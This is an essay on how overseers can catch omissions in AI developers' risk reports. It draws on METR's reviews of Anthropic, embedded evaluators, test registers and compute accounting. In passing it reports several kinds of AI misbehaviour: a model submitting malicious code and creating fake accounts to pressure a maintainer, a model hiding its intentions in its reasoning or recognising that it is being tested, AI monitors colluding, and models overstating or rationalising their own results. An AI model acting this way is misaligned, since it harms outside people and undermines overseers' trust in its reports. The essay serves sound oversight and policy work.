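METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly checked the risk reports of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, and sample data from its tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. Such a confirmation resembles the written "none" in a duty of completeness, though METR could not publish the answers.

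Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning. Such pressure can come from penalising a model for writing down bad intentions, and the model may then learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, but the first answer might have stood if METR had not followed up.

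METR judged the 2025 redactions justified and confirmed that the public version marked each one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covered a newer model, Opus 4.6. METR accepted all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Readers can see marked redactions, but Anthropic had also told METR things in private that the report did not mention at all. METR did not review whether each of these belonged in the report, which overseers looking for omissions would need to do.

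METR had two major disagreements with the Opus 4.6 report, which Anthropic had shared with it on 11 February. METR thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, because Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that survey in May. Employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five did not initially choose the lowest option, "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest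 option also covered any chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it close to zero.

In Anthropic's favour, it had published the five initial answers in the model's system card, and it told METR about the missing one. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five to change their minds, but it saw only summaries of the follow-ups. METR dropped its complaint about the miscount from an updated version of this review because it expected Anthropic to correct the error, but METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version.

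In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. If Anthropic had let only its own staff use the model, METR would have had less evidence and might have reached a different conclusion.

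In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The same day, it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's control over what METR published had varied:

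| METR's review | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review it to protect confidential information | No changes |
| March 2026 | Require redactions or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Require redactions or veto the whole review | No redactions |
| November 2026, on acceleration | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

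Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to keep out information that could speed up other AI developers. The reason is legitimate, but readers must then trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Partner states should insist on at least this right for any reviewer whose report they cannot read in full.

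### Evaluators who work inside the company

A reviewer who reads a finished report sees only what the company chose to include. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and can see decisions as staff make them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models, was itself preparing to do embedded work.

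Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving such access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto and said it could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. The acceleration assessment was subject to the wider right to redact anything non-public, so the new terms may not have covered it.

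Evaluators with this access can also test whether a company's monitoring would catch the incidents the company is supposed to report. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed making the arrangement law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the development of the most advanced AI. Amodei has an interest in the proposal because Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so the requirement would burden it less than a rival without them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats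 will control both houses of Congress from January, but that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. It proposes that they verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This should work well against false statements but, like the FBI's Woods Procedures, it would miss facts that no claim mentions. Evaluators would also have to search the company's files for those facts.

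### A register of every test

In medicine, researchers have used official records to find unreported results. Drug companies had to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of their trials, including those they never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those had been published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the FDA's assessment only 51% had.

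A test register could do the same for an AGI project. When each test starts, before anyone knows the result, the project's computers would record the test's name, the time and the model version. Every day the project would send its overseers the number of entries and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole list. The hash does not reveal the entries, so the project could keep its tests secret. Changing even one entry later would produce a different hash, so the overseers could detect the change by checking the list against the hash they had received.

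In the September report, the number of entries alone would have shown that the project ran ten tests and reported six. In a larger register the count is harder to interpret, because some tests crash and staff abandon others. Say the register has 200 entries, and the project reports 150 results and labels the other 50 "crashed or abandoned". Five of those 50 actually produced alarming results:

- If overseers open 20 entries chosen at random from all 200, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five.
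- If they open 20 of the 50 labelled "crashed or abandoned", the chance is about 93%.

Overseers should therefore focus on the entries for which the project has an excuse, and should choose the entries themselves after the project has sent the hash.

The register covers only tests run on computers connected to it, so it would miss a dangerous request that a researcher tried on a separate machine, or tests that a contractor ran elsewhere. Staff surveys also need entries, which should include both the first and final answers. In Anthropic's case, such an entry would have shown directly that one participant had not answered the crucial question.

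### Counting the computing

Training a secret model uses chips, so overseers can draw up a material balance for computing. They estimate how many operations the project's chips performed and subtract the number the project declares for training, testing and running its models.

Take a project with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days, the chips could perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the real total is lower. The project declares 2.2 × 10²⁶. The size of the gap depends on how much of the chips' capacity the project really used:

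| Capacity used | Operations performed | Declared | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

At 30%, the project has little to explain, but at 50% it could have trained a model well above the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law starts to apply. All three rates are realistic. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it used 38% to 43% of its chips' capacity when training its largest Llama 3 model. The average for a whole quarter could easily be lower, because it includes repairs, idle chips and small experiments.

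If overseers guess the rate, they will accuse honest projects. Suppose they always assume 40%, the real rate typically varies by about five percentage points either way (one standard deviation), and they investigate any gap above 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations. They would investigate an honest project in about one quarter out of ten and miss a project that hid 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations half the time. If they instead measured the rate with a typical error of one percentage point, they could lower the threshold to 0.25 × 10²⁶. They would then wrongly investigate the honest project, or miss the dishonest one, less than once in a thousand quarters.

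Electricity meters could help, since busy chips draw more power than idle ones. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a more ambitious system, in which software built into the chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights they were working on. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it had produced those weights, and inspectors would check a sample. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors could then learn the purpose of a training run as well as its size, but the system requires changing the chips and knowing where they all are.

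Current practice is much weaker. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of growth in the effective compute behind its models. Anthropic treats compute figures as commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outsiders scaled or summarised figures that still show how fast AI research is accelerating. Partner states would need the raw figures to calculate a balance, so they would have to receive them in confidence.

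Overseers would also have to settle the definitions in advance. Many AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a project could change the result by choosing the number format. It could also describe part of a training run as work for customers, but overseers could check that claim against customers' bills. As with Iraq's growth medium, a gap shows only that something is missing from the account.

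### Two accounts of one test

Two organisations involved in the same event can each write their own account of it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. Both organisations published reports in October.

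AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so each had a reason to emphasise the other's part in what went wrong. A detail deserves more weight if both accounts contain it, or if one organisation reports it against its own interest.

AISI wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted. That claim deserves an independent check, because AISI was responsible for a test that reached outsiders. The maintainer could say how much of their time the attack took up, and the software project would have its own record of the code and the accounts.

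Overseers should collect such accounts before the parties read each other's drafts, because agreement is weaker evidence once the parties have settled on a common version. Overseers should also ask people outside the project what happened to them. For example, OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it.

### Staff who can speak to overseers

An employee who knows what a report leaves out can tell overseers where to look. The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. If 20 employees know of an omission and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If the project restricts the information to three people, the chance falls to about 14%. A project may justify compartmentalisation as security, but it also makes omissions less likely to be reported.

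Kwon and Casper note that California's law protects certain employees who blow the whistle, whereas New York's new law has no such protection. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about its risk report. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of staff breaking its safety policy in connection with sabotage risks. Such an answer can mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. It also comes from the organisation the complaints would be about, so overseers should receive complaints directly.

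Routine interviews are safer for staff than a hotline, because talking to an interviewer does not single anyone out. METR got permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If a fifth of the staff knew of a problem, one randomly chosen interviewee would have an 80% chance of not knowing about it. With ten interviewees, the chance that none knew would be about 11%.

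The overseer should choose which employees to interview, and secrecy laws must allow them to answer. Partner states would have to agree in writing not to prosecute anyone for speaking to an authorised interviewer. They would also have to check what they hear, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. Sutskever's memo accusing Altman relied partly on events that Sutskever knew about only from a colleague.

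### Partner states that compare what they were told

Even if the project must give every partner the same core text, its officials can say different things in meetings. Partner states should keep minutes of these meetings in a shared file and regularly ask the project some of the same questions separately. If the project tells one government that a training run ended in June and another that it ended in August, the governments can spot the discrepancy without any technical knowledge.

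Partners may also hold different evidence. The country that hosts the data centre can obtain its electricity records, the country that makes the chips may know how many it delivered, and a third may have intelligence. Together they could estimate the project's computing better than any of them could alone. But a government may not want to share its intelligence, or may prefer to keep the project's secret because it benefits from it. Comparing what the project told each partner also won't reveal a fact that the project left out of every conversation.

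### AI that reads the reports and AI that writes them

A project can hide a fact among thousands of pages because people read slowly. At 200 pages a day, one person would need 200 working days to read the 40,000 pages of logs attached to the September report. If an AI system reads the logs first and flags 90% of the important pages and 1% of the harmless ones, an official has about 400 pages to read, which takes two days. There is a 90% chance that those pages include the password episode on page 31,207.

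An overseer's use of an AI reader removes much of the advantage a project gains from volume. But the project can run its drafts through the same reader and reword them until nothing is flagged, or use AI to produce ten times as many pages. If the reader is one of the project's own models, the project has also had the chance to shape how that model reads disclosures.

Overseers could therefore use several models from different developers, keep their choice secret and have people check a sample of the pages that no model flagged. In its March review, METR gave similar advice to Anthropic, which had used an AI system to scan its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn) for tasks that reward a model for seeking power. METR recommended using several different models, ideally with human review, because a single one might miss something or collude with the model in training.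 The scan had also failed to run on 4% of the environments, which Anthropic then had people check. Overseers need to know what share of the pages their own AI reader failed to process, since a report of "nothing found" doesn't cover those pages.

AI may also draft the report. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that models' write-ups of their own research overstated the results. METR noticed a related problem in Opus 4.6, which often rationalised incomplete solutions in its reasoning, for example by calling a flaw "unlikely to affect core functionality". Such wording in a safety report would be framing, even if no person had chosen it.

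A law that punishes only intentional deception would be hard to apply to a report drafted by an AI system, because the employee who signed it might sincerely believe it and nobody at the project might know what the system had left out. A duty of completeness avoids this problem by making the project answerable for the omission, whoever wrote the draft. The certifying officer should at least compare the summary with the original results, since a summary of an AI system's summary would repeat the first one's mistakes.

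AI drafting can also help overseers by leaving a record. If the project must keep every draft and instruction, an overseer can see whether someone told the system to play down the positive tests or deleted a paragraph about them. A person who drafts a report alone often leaves no such evidence.

### When several checks fail together

If five independent checks each have a 50% chance of revealing an omission, at least one will reveal it 97% of the time. If all five rely on the same falsified log, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance stays close to 50%. A test register, an embedded evaluator and an AI reader could all depend on records from the project's own computers. Electricity readings from the grid operator, or an account from an outside victim, would therefore add more than another review of the same files.

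**Captured reviewers.** A reviewer may become reluctant to criticise a project that pays it or gives it access. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and says that pooled or government funding would be better.

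METR's position is less commercial, but it says the companies it has worked with provide it with access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. Its published criticisms suggest that this has not silenced it. Still, a reviewer that could lose its access may avoid the question most likely to end the relationship. Partner states could reduce this pressure by paying reviewers from a common fund, appointing them for fixed terms and barring them from jobs at the project soon afterwards.

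Overseers can also fail to use their powers. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. METR later reviewed one section as part of its own assessment. An agreement between partner states could make such reviews automatic, so that nobody has to signal distrust by asking for one.

A project could withdraw evaluators' access when their findings become most damaging. Anthropic could do this because its arrangement with METR is voluntary. A government project could do it by citing a security emergency, and sometimes the emergency would be real. Partner states could allow a short suspension for a stated reason, but treat a longer one as a breach and withhold the next instalment of chips or money. They should also store the daily hashes, electricity readings and interview notes outside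 the project, so that evaluators who regain access can check whether the project changed its records while they were away.
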